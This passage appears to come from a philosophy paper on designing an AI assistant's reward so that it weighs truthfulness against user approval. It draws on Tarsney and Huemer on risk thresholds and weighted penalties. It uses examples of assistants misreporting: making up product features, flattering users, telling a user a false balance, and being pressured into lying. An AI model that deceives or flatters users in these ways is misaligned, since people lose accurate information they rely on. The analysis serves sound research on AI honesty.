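Tarsney's example is someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good and breaking one is worse than any ordinary harm. Helping the friend then dominates going to the game exactly when the promise is at least 50 per cent likely to exist. This threshold follows from the argument, so nobody has to choose it. Tarsney admits that 50 per cent looks much too permissive for serious matters, such as punishing someone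 who may be innocent, and treats it as a minimum standard that other principles could tighten.

The argument doesn't transfer easily to an assistant, because it treats keeping the promise as infinitely good and breaking it as infinitely bad. If withholding a false sentence is also infinitely good, the assistant must stay silent whenever the sentence is at least as likely to be false as true, which is essentially the same limit as s = 0.5. But if silence has only ordinary value, a useful answer with any chance of being true offers a chance of something better than silence, so silence never dominates it. The argument then gives no limit short of certainty that the answer is false, and any lower limit has to be defended in some other way.

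Tarsney's answer to the problem of adding up risks works better here. He proposes judging each choice separately, even when one physical movement carries out several. A reply with two sentences then counts as two choices, because the assistant could have included either without the other. His proposal therefore fits a priority that applies to each statement.

A limit per statement has a drawback when the choices can't be separated. Suppose a form has one yes-or-no question about whether the account is insured and its rate fixed. If each claim has a 0.6 per cent chance of being false, the risk of a false "yes" exceeds a limit of 1 per cent, although the assistant could have answered "yes" to each question separately. Tarsney concedes that the corresponding result for the skiers is extremely counterintuitive. It seems tolerable for an assistant that can normally choose its own sentences. But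 a limit per statement doesn't restrict the total number of falsehoods, so it can't justify telling users that they will never hear one.

### A rule against stating what one disbelieves

The designer could also give strict priority to honesty rather than truth, and forbid only statements that the assistant believes to be false. An assistant often can't know whether a statement is true, but it may have better access to what it believes. This rule would allow the insurance answer, because the assistant is nearly certain of it, and would still forbid the flattering reply.

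Huemer examines a similar move in ethics, which tries to avoid the problem of risk with a rule against intentionally harming innocent people, on the grounds that we know our own intentions. He notes that we might have unconscious intentions, though the rule could be limited to conscious ones. His more serious objection is that we may intentionally harm someone who is only probably guilty, so the rule still has to specify how likely innocence must be before the harm is forbidden.

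Belief also comes in degrees. If "disbelieves" means "considers less than 50 per cent likely", the assistant may flatly state a claim it thinks is 51 per cent likely. If the word means "is not completely certain of", the assistant can again state only tautologies.

A rule that only forbids the assistant from stating what it disbelieves still lets it make claims on which it has no view. Huemer imagines a bomber pilot who denies intending to harm innocent people on the grounds that he didn't care whether the people below were innocent. The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues studied often claimed that a product had a feature when they had no information either way, and a model can do this without disbelieving the claim. The designer therefore needs the stronger rule that the assistant states only what it believes, and must specify how strong that belief has to be.

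So this reply makes the limit less troublesome but doesn't eliminate it. If the assistant isn't sure enough to say that the account is insured, it can honestly say that the account is probably insured instead of staying silent, and the user still learns something.

The reply also works when small risks add up. If an assistant makes 100 independent statements and is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. The assistant should expect that at least one is probably wrong, but it hasn't lied in any of them. Most people wouldn't call an author dishonest for admitting that her book probably contains an error.

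The rule no longer gives accuracy priority. An assistant that miscalculates compound interest and sincerely reports the result still obeys it. Evans and colleagues warned that rewarding a system for stating its beliefs can even encourage it to adopt convenient ones. The designer still needs to reward accuracy separately and decide how much approval to give up for it.

### Weighing the risk

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up infinite priority. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. The weighted sum treats truthfulness this way.

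A reward function can forbid every known falsehood without giving truthfulness strict priority when the truth is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar moral theory, in which saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Under this theory, nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but an action with up to a 10 per cent chance of killing one can be acceptable.

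Approval already has an upper limit of 1. With w = 100, no gain in approval can make up for replacing a certain truth with a certain falsehood, but the largest possible gain can offset a 1 per cent risk of falsehood. The assistant gives the insurance answer because it loses 0.1 of expected reward for truthfulness and gains 0.8 for approval. Nayebi's weights also let the assistant state an uncertain forecast. This was a flaw when the aim was to guarantee truthfulness, but a designer who accepts Huemer's argument would want the assistant to state the forecast.

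The designer can therefore choose w by deciding what risk of falsehood she would accept for the greatest possible gain in approval, then setting w to 1 divided by that risk. She may want a higher w for medical questions than for film recommendations, much as OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT were stricter about truth in high-stakes domains.

### What strictness is good for

Strict rules can still be useful. A user who knows that an assistant never says what it believes to be false can take its good news at face value. If the assistant weighs honesty against her feelings, she has to wonder whether it is hiding bad news because it thinks she is too fragile to hear it.

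A strict rule is also easier to audit. If a log shows that the assistant calculated a balance of $14,800 and then told the user she would have $20,000, that one case proves a violation. If the assistant were instead allowed one false statement in 1,000, an auditor would need to check roughly 4,000 statements to distinguish that rate from two in 1,000 with reasonable confidence.

Finally, a strict rule against statements the model disbelieves is harder for users to overcome with pressure, because no amount of approval can outweigh breaking it. Under a weighted sum, enough approval can outweigh the penalty for a falsehood, so a user might get the model to lie by insisting that bad news would devastate her. The limit on approval prevents this within a single reply, but not when one falsehood raises approval for the rest of a long conversation.

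These advantages are greatest when the assistant knows that a statement is false, which is also when strictness does the least harm. A user whom the assistant refuses to flatter loses only a pleasant false belief. Strictness does more harm if it stops the assistant from telling her that her account is almost certainly insured, because she needed to know that.
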